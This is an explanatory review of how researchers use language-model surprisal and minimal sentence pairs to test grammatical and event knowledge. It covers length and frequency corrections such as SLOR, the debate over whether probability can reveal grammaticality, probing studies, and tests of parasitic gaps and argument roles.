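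The pairs gave misleading results because the human translations were unlike anything the small systems would write. When Vamvas and Sennrich built the pairs from machine translations instead, the scores rose to 98.7% and 99.6%. Part of the rise may be due to easier sentences, since Vamvas and Sennrich kept only the machine translations whose correctness they could check against the human ones. But the new pairs were also much closer in score to the systems' own best translations, as they should be if this explanation is right.

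Vamvas and Sennrich recommend machine-written pairs for predicting what a system will produce, but they also see a use for human-written pairs in testing how it handles unfamiliar text. Gulordava and colleagues' nonsense sentences serve the second purpose.

### Longer targets and rarer words

A target with more tokens or rarer words usually has a higher surprisal, whatever its grammar, as with the sentences about snails and crustaceans. Researchers commonly correct for this in three ways. Let L be the target's log-probability (the negative of its surprisal), n its number of tokens, and U the sum of its tokens' unigram log-probabilities, which depend only on how often each token occurs in a large body of text.

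- Mean log-probability: L / n
- Unigram-corrected log-probability: L − U
- Syntactic log-odds ratio (SLOR): (L − U) / n

The mean corrects for length, the unigram correction for word frequency, and SLOR for both. *Sentence-Level Fluency Evaluation* (2018) motivates SLOR with two equally fluent sentences that differ only in the words "France" and "Tuvalu". The table adds a third, longer sentence. The values of L and U are invented and given in bits. Each word and full stop counts as one token.

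| Sentence | n | L | U | Mean | L − U | SLOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She lives in France. | 5 | −20 | −40 | −4.0 | 20 | 4.0 |
| She lives in Tuvalu. | 5 | −29 | −49 | −5.8 | 20 | 4.0 |
| She lives in France with her brother. | 8 | −32 | −64 | −4.0 | 32 | 4.0 |

The first sentence has a higher total log-probability than the other two. Taking the mean gives the longer sentence the same score as the first but still penalises "Tuvalu". The unigram correction removes that penalty but favours the longer sentence. Only SLOR gives all three the same score.

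SLOR is closely related to the correction for competing wordings, since both compare a string's probability in its context with its probability without the relevant context. Hu and colleagues (2025) show that SLOR is the average pointwise mutual information between each token and the tokens before it. Researchers can also apply SLOR to part of a sentence. *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena* (2024) scored only the construction under study, given the words before it, and estimated U with the language model's tokeniser so that both terms covered the same tokens.

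### When dividing by length goes wrong

Dividing the target's total surprisal by its number of tokens assumes that each extra token adds about the same surprisal. But once a model has processed the first part of a word, the rest is often easy to predict, so the extra tokens add little to the total and lower the average.

Take "yodel" and "yodels" again, with "yodel" as one token and "yodels" as the same token plus "s". Suppose the first token has a surprisal of 12 bits, and "s" has 3 bits after a singular subject and 8 after a plural one. "Yodels" then averages 7.5 bits per token after a singular subject and 10 after a plural one. Both averages are below the 12 bits for "yodel", so the mean favours the singular verb whatever the subject. Averaging therefore replaces the summed surprisal's bias towards the plural with a bias towards the singular. *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*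 (2025) found this singular bias in real models. After early training, two-token singular verbs always had a higher mean log-probability than their one-token plurals.

*Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (Babarytskyi, Babarytskyi and Savanevych, 2026) scored 1,444 Ukrainian minimal pairs both ways with 19 models. In standard Ukrainian, a name takes a special ending, the vocative, when the speaker addresses the person. The vocative forms averaged 0.46 tokens longer than the ordinary forms, which might have put them at a disadvantage.

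| Type of pair | Accuracy by total | Accuracy by mean |
|---|---|---|
| Vocative | 15.3% | 32.3% |
| Subject-verb agreement | 95.1% | 88.6% |
| Verbs and the case they require | 76.8% | 66.4% |
| Expressions copied from Russian | 77.3% | 64.9% |

Dividing by length doubled the vocative score but lowered the others. Reporting only one measure would therefore change how badly the models appear to handle the vocative. Their vocative scores are far below chance on both measures, however, so length isn't the main cause of the low scores. A model with extra training on Ukrainian text scored 95.0% on the vocative by the mean, which also suggests that the other models' low scores reflect what they learned and not just the scoring rule. Babarytskyi and colleagues report both measures throughout, which is sensible whenever token counts differ. Other recent benchmarks use only the mean, including *CxMP*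 (2026), which tests whether models pick up the meanings of grammatical constructions.

### Does one correction suit every model?

SLOR gives word frequency the same weight for every model, which early evidence suggested was too rigid. Previous work had found SLOR the best predictor of human ratings, but *Do We Need Neural Models to Explain Human Judgments of Acceptability?* (2019) found that it performed poorly with the models tested in that paper.

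Tjuatja, Neubig and colleagues (2025), in *What Goes Into a LM Acceptability Judgment?*, replaced the fixed weights with two numbers that they estimated separately for each model:

score = (L − βU + γ) / n

With β = 1 and γ = 0, this is SLOR. A β below 1 means SLOR corrects too much for frequency. A positive γ raises the scores of short sentences most, so it offsets overcorrection for length. They estimated β and γ from people's acceptability ratings of 1,450 English sentences, using Pythia and OPT models of many sizes, and checked the fit on held-out sentences.

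For every model, β was below 1 and γ was above 0, so SLOR corrected too much for both word frequency and sentence length. The new score correlated better with the human ratings than SLOR did, by up to 0.17. Most of the improvement came from fitting γ. Fitting β alone made little difference, though it helped once γ was also fitted.

Larger models needed a smaller correction for frequency because they were better at using context to predict rare words. In the example, suppose a larger model raises the log-probability of the "Tuvalu" sentence from −29 to −27 and leaves the first "France" sentence at −20. SLOR is then 4.4 for "Tuvalu" and 4.0 for "France", so the "Tuvalu" sentence scores higher only because its word is rarer. Setting β to 7/9, or about 0.78, would make the two scores equal again.

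Comparing models by SLOR can therefore mix differences in grammar with differences in how much correction each model needs. Estimating the weights solves this only where human ratings exist, and weights estimated from 1,450 English sentences may not suit other languages or kinds of text. *Meaning Beyond Truth Conditions* (2025), which used SLOR because its sentences shared neither context nor continuation, also notes that there is no standard for interpreting absolute SLOR values. Matching the targets for length and frequency when writing the items avoids most of these problems, and then the plain total is enough.

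### Where the violation shows up

Even with well-matched targets, an experimenter can miss an effect by measuring surprisal over the wrong part of the sentence. The word that makes a sentence ungrammatical is not always the one they would first think to measure.

| Contrast | Where surprisal should differ |
|---|---|
| "Victoria finds this/these book" | At "book", one word after the sentences diverge |
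| "All fitters are lauded/toiled by most laymen" | At the verb, before "by" |
| "The officer experiences/experience joy" | Partly at the verb and partly at "joy" |
| "The child forgotten/kicked in the chaos found her way" | At "found", four words after the sentences diverge |

The first pair differs only in the determiner, but scoring the determiner alone would miss the error, because "Victoria finds these" can begin a grammatical sentence. Suppose "this" has a surprisal of 5 bits and "these" 7, and "books" has 14 bits after "this" and 6 after "these". If we score only the determiner, the ungrammatical "this books" gets 2 bits less surprisal than "these books", because "this" is more common. If we also score the noun, "this books" gets 19 bits and "these books" 13, so the model passes.

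The second pair has the opposite problem. A model that has learned that "toil" takes no object should already have a high surprisal at "toiled" after "are". An experimenter might start measuring at "by", because "by most laymen" shows the sentence to be passive. That span would miss the violation if "by" is no more surprising after "toiled" than after "lauded", which may well be the case.

In the third pair, "experience" could still be a noun, as Newman and colleagues noted. "Joy" makes that reading much less likely, so some of the surprisal caused by the wrong verb form may appear only at "joy". A score for the verb alone would then understate what the model has learned. The fourth contrast is a garden-path effect, and both versions are grammatical. Hu and colleagues measure it at "found" because that is the first word that conflicts with reading "kicked" as the main verb.

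These predictions come from the grammar of each sentence, so a researcher can choose the span before looking at any surprisals, instead of picking the word that happens to show the largest difference.

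## Can the probability of a sentence show what a model knows about grammar?

Probability and grammaticality are different properties of a sentence. In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky illustrated the difference with "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". It makes no sense, and nobody was likely to write it before he did. English speakers still recognise it as grammatical and reject the same words in reverse order, "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless". Chomsky wrote that if we ranked strings of equal length by their statistical resemblance to English, we would find grammatical and ungrammatical ones scattered throughout the list.

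An ungrammatical sentence can also be more probable than a grammatical one. Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, compare "The key to the cabinets are on the table" with a longer, grammatical sentence about a key too rusty to go into its lock. People almost certainly produce the first sentence more often, because its agreement error is common and its content is ordinary. A model that predicts text well should therefore assign some ungrammatical sentences a higher probability than some grammatical ones.

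The linguist Roni Katzir went further in 2023 and called the distinction between likelihood and grammaticality "entirely foreign" to language models. If Katzir is right, researchers cannot validly infer grammatical knowledge from surprisal, whatever context or target span they choose.

### Messages and errors

Hu and colleagues offer the most developed defence of the method in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, a 2025 preprint that became a journal article in 2026. Their theory starts from how text comes about. A writer has a message, m, and either puts it into words according to the grammar (G = 1) or makes an error (G = 0). The probability of a string s is a sum over every message that could have led to it, with or without an error:

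P(s) = Σ P(s | m, G) · P(G | m) · P(m), for every message m and both values of G

P(m), the message probability, is how likely anyone is to express the content m. P(G | m) is the chance of getting the grammar right or wrong when expressing it, and P(s | m, G) is the chance of producing the string s given both.

Nobody could compute the whole sum, but a few assumptions simplify it:

- Each message has exactly one grammatical wording, and each grammatical string expresses exactly one message. (The choice between equivalent wordings counts as part of the message.)
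- Errors are rare, with a probability of about ε that depends little on the message.
- Each error is one of K possible errors, and every additional error makes a string much less probable.
- The strings under test are not one slip away from other messages that are vastly more probable than their own.

A grammatical string s then gets nearly all its probability from writers who meant m and made no error, so P(s) ≈ P(m). Now take an ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from s, and suppose that m is the only message it could plausibly express. Its probability is P(s′) ≈ (ε/K) · P(m). Dividing one by the other cancels P(m), which leaves a difference in surprisal that depends only on the error:

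S(s′) − S(s) ≈ log₂(K/ε)

If s′ more plausibly comes from a different message, m′, the messages no longer cancel. Writing S(m) for −log₂ P(m), the difference becomes:

S(s′) − S(s) ≈ [S(m′) − S(m)] + log₂(K/ε)

The term in brackets compares the two messages, and the last term is a penalty for the error. Researchers who study grammar want to measure this penalty. A model that had learned nothing about agreement would treat "The moon emerge" as an ordinary wording, and its penalty would be close to zero.

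### One moon or several

Hu and colleagues illustrate the theory with the eight strings that combine "The" or "A", "moon" or "moons", and "emerge" or "emerges". Three are grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives "The moons emerge" a higher surprisal than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The message terms of these two strings are very different, because people write about one moon far more often than about several, so the higher surprisal doesn't show that GPT-2 failed to learn agreement.

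Their other example compares "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". The second is ungrammatical but may well be more probable, because sentences about an unnamed "he" are much more common than sentences about anyone called Cordelia.

The table shows both cases with invented numbers. An error rate of 1/128 and 8 possible errors give a penalty of log₂ 1,024, or 10 bits.

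| Grammatical / ungrammatical | Message term | Penalty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The moon emerges / The moon emerge | 0 | 10 | 10 bits |
| The moons emerge / The moon emerge | −12 | 10 | −2 bits |
| Cordelia went … herself / Cordelia went … himself | 0 | 10 | 10 bits |
| Cordelia went … herself / He went … herself | −14 | 10 | −4 bits |

The model penalises the error equally in all four rows. It "fails" the second and fourth comparisons only because the ungrammatical string expresses a much more probable message than the grammatical one.

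Two sentences can differ by a single letter and still convey different messages, as "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerge" can. "The moon emerge" could be a slip for either "The moons emerge" or "The moon emerges", and the more common message is the likelier source. Futrell (2026) uses a similar pair in lecture slides, "The keys to the cabinets are rusty" and "The key to the cabinets are rusty". GPT-2 makes the grammatical sentence about 3.25 times as probable, a difference of 1.7 bits. The ungrammatical sentence could be a slip for "The key to the cabinets is rusty", so the difference reflects both the penalty for the error and how often people write about one key rather than several. Changing the verb instead of the noun would give a cleaner measurement.

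### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues tested the theory's three predictions on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B, and the Chinese models were a GPT-2 trained on Chinese text and a Chinese version of Llama-3-8B.

If message probability matters, both members of a pair should be improbable when their message is unusual and probable when it is common. Their log-probabilities should therefore correlate across pairs, and the correlation should weaken as the two messages diverge. The researchers estimated this divergence by using a separate network to convert each sentence into a vector, called an embedding, and measuring the distance between the two vectors. The correlations were strong for both languages and generally fell as the distance grew. This is a weak test, since two sentences that share nearly all their words would have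 similar probabilities on almost any theory. It mainly rules out that a model treats all ungrammatical strings as equally improbable.

The prediction about human judgments is more demanding. People's acceptability ratings reflect both a sentence's grammar and its plausibility. Within a matched pair, plausibility should cancel, so the difference in ratings should correlate with the difference in log-probability. Hu and colleagues tested this with existing ratings on a seven-point scale, for pairs drawn from articles in the journal *Linguistic Inquiry* and from a Chinese syntax textbook. They first removed the most dissimilar pairs, such as a sentence about bruised apples paired with "The submarine emerged an abrupt emergence". The differences correlated in both languages, and in English the correlation weakened as the messages in a pair became less similar, as the theory predicts.

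In Chinese it showed no clear decline. Hu and colleagues suggest that the Chinese pairs vary less in distance, that Chinese ratings may reflect somewhat different factors, or that the Chinese embeddings are less accurate. The small dataset is another likely reason. The analysis splits its 213 pairs into ten groups by distance, so each correlation comes from about 20 pairs at most. The Chinese result doesn't support this part of the theory, but it isn't strong evidence against it either.

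The last prediction is that probability will separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when researchers pool all the sentences and ignore the pairing, because differences between messages no longer cancel. The usual measure of separation is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly chosen ungrammatical one. An AUC of 0.5 means no separation, and 1 means perfect separation.

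Hu and colleagues pooled five English datasets and tested how well total log-probability and four corrected scores, including the mean log-probability and SLOR, separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The AUC never rose above 0.75. The mean and SLOR did best, which suggests that correcting for length helps a little. Within each pair, the same models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time.

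Poor separation is only weak evidence for the theory, because a model that had learned no grammar would also separate the sentences poorly. The case for grammatical knowledge comes from poor separation together with good accuracy on pairs.

### Should there be a threshold?

Critics had already objected that probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly. Leivada, Dentella and Günther (2024), in *Evaluating the Language Abilities of Large Language Models vs. Humans*, argue that if probability carries information about grammaticality, some surprisal threshold should divide the two. They looked for the best threshold for each of 13 models on BLiMP and on a smaller set of sentences. The best thresholds classified only 55% to 61% of sentences correctly.

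Leivada and colleagues also accuse the defenders of a double standard. They hold that grammaticality is never a matter of comparison or degree. People can judge a sentence on its own, so a model that needs a matched sentence for comparison already differs from them.

No threshold on total probability can separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, however much grammar a model has learned. Suppose a model gives some ungrammatical sentence a probability of one in a billion. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most a billion strings can be at least that probable. But a language has infinitely many grammatical sentences, since there is no limit on their length, so nearly all of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one.

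Even among sentences of ordinary length, a probability threshold can fail to separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences when the model's grammar is perfect. Suppose every error adds exactly 10 bits of surprisal, and message surprisals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 bits. The model then gives the grammatical sentence in every matched pair the higher probability. But if we pool the sentences, the AUC is 0.64 and the best threshold classifies only 60% correctly, about what Leivada and colleagues found. If the standard deviation were 5 bits, the AUC would be 0.92. Errors add the same surprisal in both cases, so the AUC partly measures how varied the test sentences are.

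Hu and colleagues find it puzzling that the probabilities overlap so much, given that language models nearly always write grammatical text. A possible explanation follows from their own theory, in which the probabilities of all ungrammatical strings add up to only about ε. A program that picks strings according to their probability will therefore seldom produce an ungrammatical one, whereas a threshold test counts every sentence in the test set equally, including grammatical sentences that hardly anyone would write.

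Hu and colleagues answer the charge of a double standard by arguing that a fair test has to suit what it is testing, and that nobody should judge a squirrel's intelligence with a Rubik's cube. This is reasonable, because a sentence's total probability has to reflect how often people say things, so it was never likely to be a model's counterpart of a human judgment. But the critics are right that people can judge single sentences, and accuracy on pairs of sentences can't show that a model has a comparable ability.

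### Cold water, cold tears and cold laptops

*Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (Leivada and seven others, 2025, revised 2026) tests the method with a different experiment, which examines whether ungrammaticality affects surprisal differently from other kinds of oddness.

The experimenters wrote 50 ordinary sentences and compared each with four altered versions:

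| Condition | Example | Predicted rise in surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | John was craving a glass of cold water. | (baseline) |
| Less frequent | John was craving a glass of cold beer. | Smallest |
| Pragmatically odd | John was craving a glass of cold tears. | Small |
| Semantically odd | John was craving a glass of cold laptops. | Medium |
| Ungrammatical | John was craving a glass of water cold. | Largest |

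They treat tears as just an odd thing to crave, since a person could drink them, but laptops as a violation of the sentence's meaning requirements. They reason that if surprisal is a proxy for grammaticality, the ungrammatical version should stand out.

They tested eight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Pythia, Mistral, DeepSeek, Olmo and Qwen families. Surprisal for the less frequent version did not differ reliably from the baseline in any of the models. The other three versions each raised surprisal by at least 7.8 bits more than the less frequent version did.

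In all eight models, the semantically odd version raised surprisal significantly more than the ungrammatical one, by 2.3 to 4.7 bits. The pragmatically odd version did not differ significantly from the ungrammatical one in seven models, but in the eighth, a DeepSeek model, it raised surprisal by 2.3 bits more. With 50 items the estimates are imprecise, and for the larger Qwen model the confidence interval for the pragmatic comparison runs from −0.2 to 2.8 bits. Still, the data don't support the idea that ungrammaticality has the largest effect.

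The paper's main argument is that ungrammaticality raises a sentence's surprisal, but high surprisal doesn't prove that a sentence is ungrammatical, because other kinds of oddness can raise it too. Similarly, too much salt in a dish will make a diner grimace, but so could too much oregano. If an experiment serves only salty and unsalted dishes, grimaces will track salt perfectly and may seem to be a test for it. On this view, minimal-pair experiments have made surprisal look like a test for ungrammaticality by leaving out every other kind of oddness.

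Suppose, for example, that a test set has 50 ungrammatical sentences and 50 of each of the two kinds of odd but grammatical sentences, and that 90% of each group have surprisal above some threshold. Then 45 ungrammatical sentences and 90 grammatical ones are above the threshold, so a sentence above it has only a one in three chance of being ungrammatical.

### What the experiment refutes

The theory of Hu and colleagues allows the grammatical but odd version to have higher surprisal than the ungrammatical one. "Water cold" has the same words as "cold water" and almost certainly the same intended message, so its extra surprisal should come mostly from the penalty for being ungrammatical. "Cold laptops" is grammatical and has no penalty, but its message is extremely improbable. The theory puts no upper limit on how improbable a message can be, so the effect of an odd message can be smaller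 or larger than the penalty. Only the comparison between "cold water" and "water cold" tests the theory's prediction about grammar, and in that comparison the ungrammatical version had higher surprisal on average in all eight models.

So the experiment refutes the claim that high surprisal identifies ungrammatical sentences, but not the claim that Hu and colleagues make. They start with a pair of sentences that linguists already know to differ in grammaticality and test whether the model responds to the difference. In the salt example, this is like testing whether the diner can taste salt, rather than whether a dish is salty, and serving two dishes that differ only in salt is the right way to do that.

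The objection does limit the method. Surprisal can't identify which sentences are ungrammatical, because the experimenter needs to know that before building the pairs. Researchers can also conclude less from unmatched sentences, including many that earlier papers have published as pairs. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish* also argues that models may assign low probability to patterns missing from their training data without having learned any rule. Matching the two sentences' messages doesn't exclude that, since a lower probability doesn't show why the model disfavours a string.

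The choice of error also makes the ungrammatical condition a weak example of ungrammaticality. The experimenters acknowledge that Spanish and other Romance languages allow adjectives after nouns, and that models trained on many languages may have picked up this order. They also tested only one type of violation per condition. Even in English, "John was craving a glass of water cold" could continue "enough to numb his teeth", so the string becomes ungrammatical only at the full stop. "A glass of water" is also a very common phrase, which probably lowers the surprisal of "water" in the ungrammatical version. A different error, such as "John were craving a glass of cold water", might have given a different ranking.

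### Can anyone check that two sentences share a message?

The defence depends on matched messages, but in this theory an ungrammatical string has no meaning of its own, only a set of messages that its writer may have intended. If researchers decide after the fact which pairs match, they could excuse any model preference for an ungrammatical sentence by saying that the sentence's message must have been more probable.

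Hu and colleagues avoid this by measuring similarity with embeddings, which they compute without using the test model's probabilities. They acknowledge that this is an approximation. Ideally, they would find the grammatical sentence nearest to the faulty one and compare its meaning with that of the faulty sentence's partner, but this is hard to do for hundreds of thousands of pairs. An embedding might also shift because a sentence is ungrammatical, even if its message hasn't changed. The similarity measure would then partly reflect grammaticality, which the matching is supposed to isolate.

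Human corrections would give a more independent check on whether the sentences in a pair are well matched. Before running any model, a researcher could show people only the ungrammatical sentences and ask them to write what the author meant. If nearly everyone turns "a glass of water cold" into "a glass of cold water", the pair is well matched. If most people turn "The moon emerge" into "The moon emerges", then "The moons emerge" is the wrong sentence to pair with it.

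Some constructions would probably fail this check however carefully the experimenter wrote the items. Agreement errors are easy to correct, but it's less obvious how to repair "I know who Alex said whether your friend insulted yesterday". People might drop "whether", split the sentence in two or give up. The assumption that every message has exactly one grammatical wording is least convincing for island violations like this one, which are among the constructions linguists most want to test.

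### Is grammaticality separate from probability inside the network?

A model's output probabilities combine grammar with everything else that affects which words come next, but grammar might be more separate in its hidden states. A hidden state is a long list of numbers that the network computes at each token. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of those numbers. If a linear probe can distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, the hidden states contain that information in an accessible form.

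Wang and colleagues trained probes on 50,000 sentences from newspapers and books, and on copies they had damaged by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. Using six base models of 1 to 9 billion parameters, they tested the probes on human-made benchmarks, including CoLA, a collection of single sentences labelled as acceptable or unacceptable. The ranges below cover the confidence intervals for all six models. The probability score is mean log-probability per token.

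| Test | Probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BLiMP, accuracy on pairs | 75–80% | 80–88% |
| BLiMP, AUC for pooled sentences | 0.58–0.62 | 0.71–0.79 |
| CoLA, AUC | 0.62–0.70 | 0.74–0.82 |

The probes beat probability on grammar but did worse on pairs that differ only in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", as one would expect if they respond more to grammar than to the message. On BLiMP, their scores correlated only weakly with log-probability, at 0.23 to 0.31. This is direct evidence against the view that language models lack the distinction entirely. It also partly meets the demand for judgments of single sentences, although an AUC of 0.79 means that the scores of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences still overlap considerably.

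A probe trained on ordinary data could still rely on probability, since grammatical sentences are more probable on average. Li and Kim (2026) tested for this in 25 models in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*. They used an even simpler probe, based only on the difference between the average hidden states for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In one condition, they built the probe from the least probable fifth of the grammatical sentences and the most probable fifth of the ungrammatical ones. A probe that relied on probability should then have misclassified new sentences, but accuracy fell by at most 3.2 percentage points in any model.

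The separation from meaning was less complete. Li and Kim built probes from one grammatical construction and found that they worked on other constructions in 56% of cases, and on datasets about plausibility, truth and similar properties in 11% of cases. So the direction in the hidden states that best separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences also carries some information about other kinds of acceptability.

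The probe's success also depended on model size. In a test of all 67 parts of BLiMP, the probe worked on 13% of them for the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters, and on 94% for Qwen3-14B. In small models, comparing probabilities within pairs detected more grammatical contrasts than comparing probe scores did, but in larger models the probe often detected more.

Neither study shows that the models use this information when they predict text. The experimenters also supplied the labels, so a probe shows that a distinction is available in the hidden states, but not that the model would draw it on its own. Still, the studies answer the "cold laptops" objection better than any measurement of surprisal could, because they test grammar and plausibility separately. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish* itself calls for such work.

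### The argument from rare constructions

Some critics accept that probability can be informative about grammar and use it to argue that language models have not learned enough. They dispute the claim that a general-purpose learner can acquire grammar from text alone. According to the opposing argument, from the poverty of the stimulus, children come to know more about their language than they could have learned from the speech around them, so some of that knowledge must be innate.

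Wilcox and colleagues had challenged this argument by showing that language models learn about fillers, gaps and islands. In 2024, Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir replied with rarer constructions in which two gaps depend on each other, such as across-the-board movement. "I know who John met and Mary insulted" is grammatical because both halves have a gap, but "I know who John met and Mary insulted Bill" is not.

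The other is the parasitic gap, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse soon". Here "who" fills two gaps, one after "about" and one after "amuse". The gap after "about" is inside the subject, which is an island, and is acceptable only because of the later gap. The sentence becomes ungrammatical if "Anna" fills the later gap, as in "I know who the story about is likely to amuse Anna soon".

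Pistotti, Brown and Witbrock (2025), in *Evaluating The Impact of Stimulus Quality in Investigations of LLM Language Performance*, describe the design and results for parasitic gaps. Lan and his co-authors used a small set of rules to generate 8,064 items with four versions each:

| | Gap after "annoy" | No gap after "annoy" |
|---|---|---|
| With "who" | I know who John's talking to is about to annoy soon. (grammatical) | I know who John's talking to is about to annoy you soon. (ungrammatical) |
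| With "that" | I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy soon. (ungrammatical) | I know that John's talking to Mary is about to annoy you soon. (grammatical) |

They scored each item in two ways. GPT-2 passes the direct test if "soon" has a lower surprisal than "you" after "who … annoy", which happened on only 5.6% of items. It passes the relative test if its preference for "soon" over "you" is stronger with "who" than with "that", which happened on 68.8%. Lan and his co-authors took the poor performance as support for the poverty of the stimulus. A follow-up, *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025), tested eight models on both constructions and again concluded that a learner without linguistic biases would not acquire them from a realistic amount of text.

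"You" is much more common than "soon" after "annoy", so the direct test requires the effect of grammar to outweigh a large difference in frequency. The relative test subtracts that difference, as a licensing interaction does. GPT-2's scores suggest that "who" usually shifted its predictions in the right direction, but seldom by enough to reverse the preference for "you". That is some grasp of the construction, though a much weaker one than people are supposed to have.

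Pistotti and colleagues argue that problems with the test sentences partly explain the results. "John's talking to" can mean "John is talking to", which removes the intended island. Other items have complicated subjects, such as "Bob's decision to dance with". Removing the ambiguous items raised GPT-2's scores only slightly, to 7.0% on the direct test and 72.9% on the relative one. Pistotti and colleagues then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write ten new items with simpler subjects like "the story about". GPT-2 scored 60% on the direct test and 80% on the relative one with these items.

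Simpler subjects may not be the main cause of the rise from 7% to 60%. The new items also replaced "you" with names such as "Anna", and any particular name is much less probable than "you". That makes the direct test easier regardless of what the model has learned about parasitic gaps. The change has little effect on the relative test, where the score rose only from 73% to 80%. Ten items are too few to show that cleaner sentences improve GPT-2's performance on the relative test.

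Hu and colleagues' theory suggests another problem with the original items. The version with "who" and "you" is close to "I know that whoever John's talking to is about to annoy you soon", which is grammatical and expresses a simpler message. If someone who wrote that version most likely meant this, the two versions with "who" express different messages, so the model's preference for the one with "you" is poor evidence that it hasn't learned parasitic gaps.

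A fair test would need many more hand-checked items, objects that are equally common in both versions, and people's judgments of the same sentences. Those judgments are essential because parasitic gaps are hard to process, and English speakers may not prefer the grammatical version as reliably as the argument requires. Testing newer models would also be useful, but they train on far more text than any child hears, so a failure would support the poverty of the stimulus more strongly than a success would undermine it.

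## When a model prefers the right sentence, what else could explain it?

A model that gives "The teacher bought the laptop" a higher probability than "The laptop bought the teacher" may have learned who usually buys what, or it may have learned only that "teacher bought" is a more common sequence than "laptop bought", or that buyers are alive. The preference is evidence that the model knows who usually buys what only if the experiment rules out the simpler explanations.

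| Cheaper explanation | How it produces the right answer | A control that detects it |
|---|---|---|
| Word association | "The actor won the award" beats "The actor won the battle" because "actor" and "award" occur in the same texts | Use the same words in both sentences, or put the more closely associated word in the wrong one |
| Frequent word sequences | "Teacher bought" is more common than "laptop bought" | Score the pairs with a model that only counts short sequences |
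| Regularities in the test items | The verb ends in "-ed" in every plausible sentence and in "-ing" in every implausible one | Reverse the pattern in half the items |
| Items seen in training | A famous test story appears online with its answer | Write new items, or alter old ones so that the right answer changes |
| A narrower rule | The model has learned that buyers are alive, but not who usually buys what | Use pairs that the narrower rule can't decide |

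### Impossible events and unlikely ones

In *Event knowledge in large language models*, Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022) built most of their sentence pairs by swapping two nouns. When one noun names a person and the other an object, the new sentence usually describes something impossible, like a laptop buying a teacher. When both nouns name people, it often describes something that is only unlikely, as when "The nanny tutored the boy" becomes "The boy tutored the nanny". Both sentences in a swapped pair contain the same words, so word frequency and associations that ignore word order can't explain why a model prefers one of them.

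The five models tested, from BERT (2018) to MPT (2023), preferred the plausible sentence in an average of 96% of the impossible-event pairs and 78% of the unlikely-event pairs. People's average ratings were higher for the plausible sentence in 100% and 95% of those pairs.

The unlikely events were also harder for people, which could explain part of the gap. But the models did worse than people on two other sets where people were nearly unanimous. They scored 89% on pairs like "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle", and 85% on a small set of swaps like "The cop is arresting the criminal".

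Simpler models reproduce part of this result. One that scored only how strongly each noun is associated with the verb as its subject or object got 66% of the impossible-event pairs right, and a more elaborate model of typical event participants got 90%. Neither did better than chance on the unlikely events. A rule that agents, such as buyers, are alive would produce the same pattern, since it doesn't distinguish a nanny from a boy. The large models' 78% on the unlikely events is therefore better evidence of event knowledge than their 96% on the impossible ones.

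Kauf and colleagues also tested whether models score sentences similarly when synonyms replace the words. Scores for sentences like "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The instructor purchased the computer" correlated at 0.56 at most in any model, compared with 0.90 for human ratings. Rarer words lower a sentence's probability even in a model with perfect event knowledge, so the low correlation isn't clear evidence that the models' knowledge depends on particular words. A more informative test would be whether a model still prefers the plausible sentence in each pair after the words change.

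Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, later also found a gap between impossible and unlikely events in the base and instruction-tuned versions of three 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral, Falcon and MPT. Accuracy was 93% to 97% on impossible events and 71% to 82% on unlikely ones. Instruction tuning didn't close the gap, and it lowered Mistral's score on unlikely events from 82% to 73%. All these models are now old, so the size of the gap in current ones is unknown.

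### Measuring roles at the verb

A whole-sentence score combines the evidence from every word. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (Lee, Nair and Feldman, 2024) instead measures surprisal at the verb. An argument role is a participant's part in an event, such as the person serving or the person being served.

The test sentences came from experiments that had recorded people's N400, an electrical brain response that reflects how strongly a reader expected a word. The models tested were three sizes of GPT-2, two of BERT and two of RoBERTa.

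| Change | Plausible / implausible | Early human response | Rise in model surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped nouns (120 items) | which customer the waitress **served** / which waitress the customer **served** | No clear difference | Small, and absent in the smallest GPT-2 |
| Replaced noun (120 items) | which illustrator the author had **hired** / which readers the author had **hired** | Clear difference | Larger |
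| Changed verb form (96 items) | The hearty meal was **devoured** / was **devouring** | No clear difference | Largest in every model |

When the experimenters replace a noun, a model can detect the problem through word association alone, because "illustrator" goes better with "hired" than "readers" does. When they swap the nouns, the words before the verb are the same and only the nouns' roles differ. The smaller effect for swaps therefore suggests that much of the models' success with replaced nouns comes from association.

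People also respond more weakly to swapped roles at first, although they soon understand who served whom. But their early responses to swapped nouns and changed verb forms are alike, which wasn't true of any model. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models don't use one shared process to compute how verbs relate to roles, and probably rely on cues from particular words.

The changed verb forms are a weak test of roles because the context stays the same and the target changes. A model could prefer "devoured" because "was devoured" is a more common phrase than "was devouring". Adding "The hungry boy was devouring/devoured", where the right answer is "devouring", would expose such a preference.

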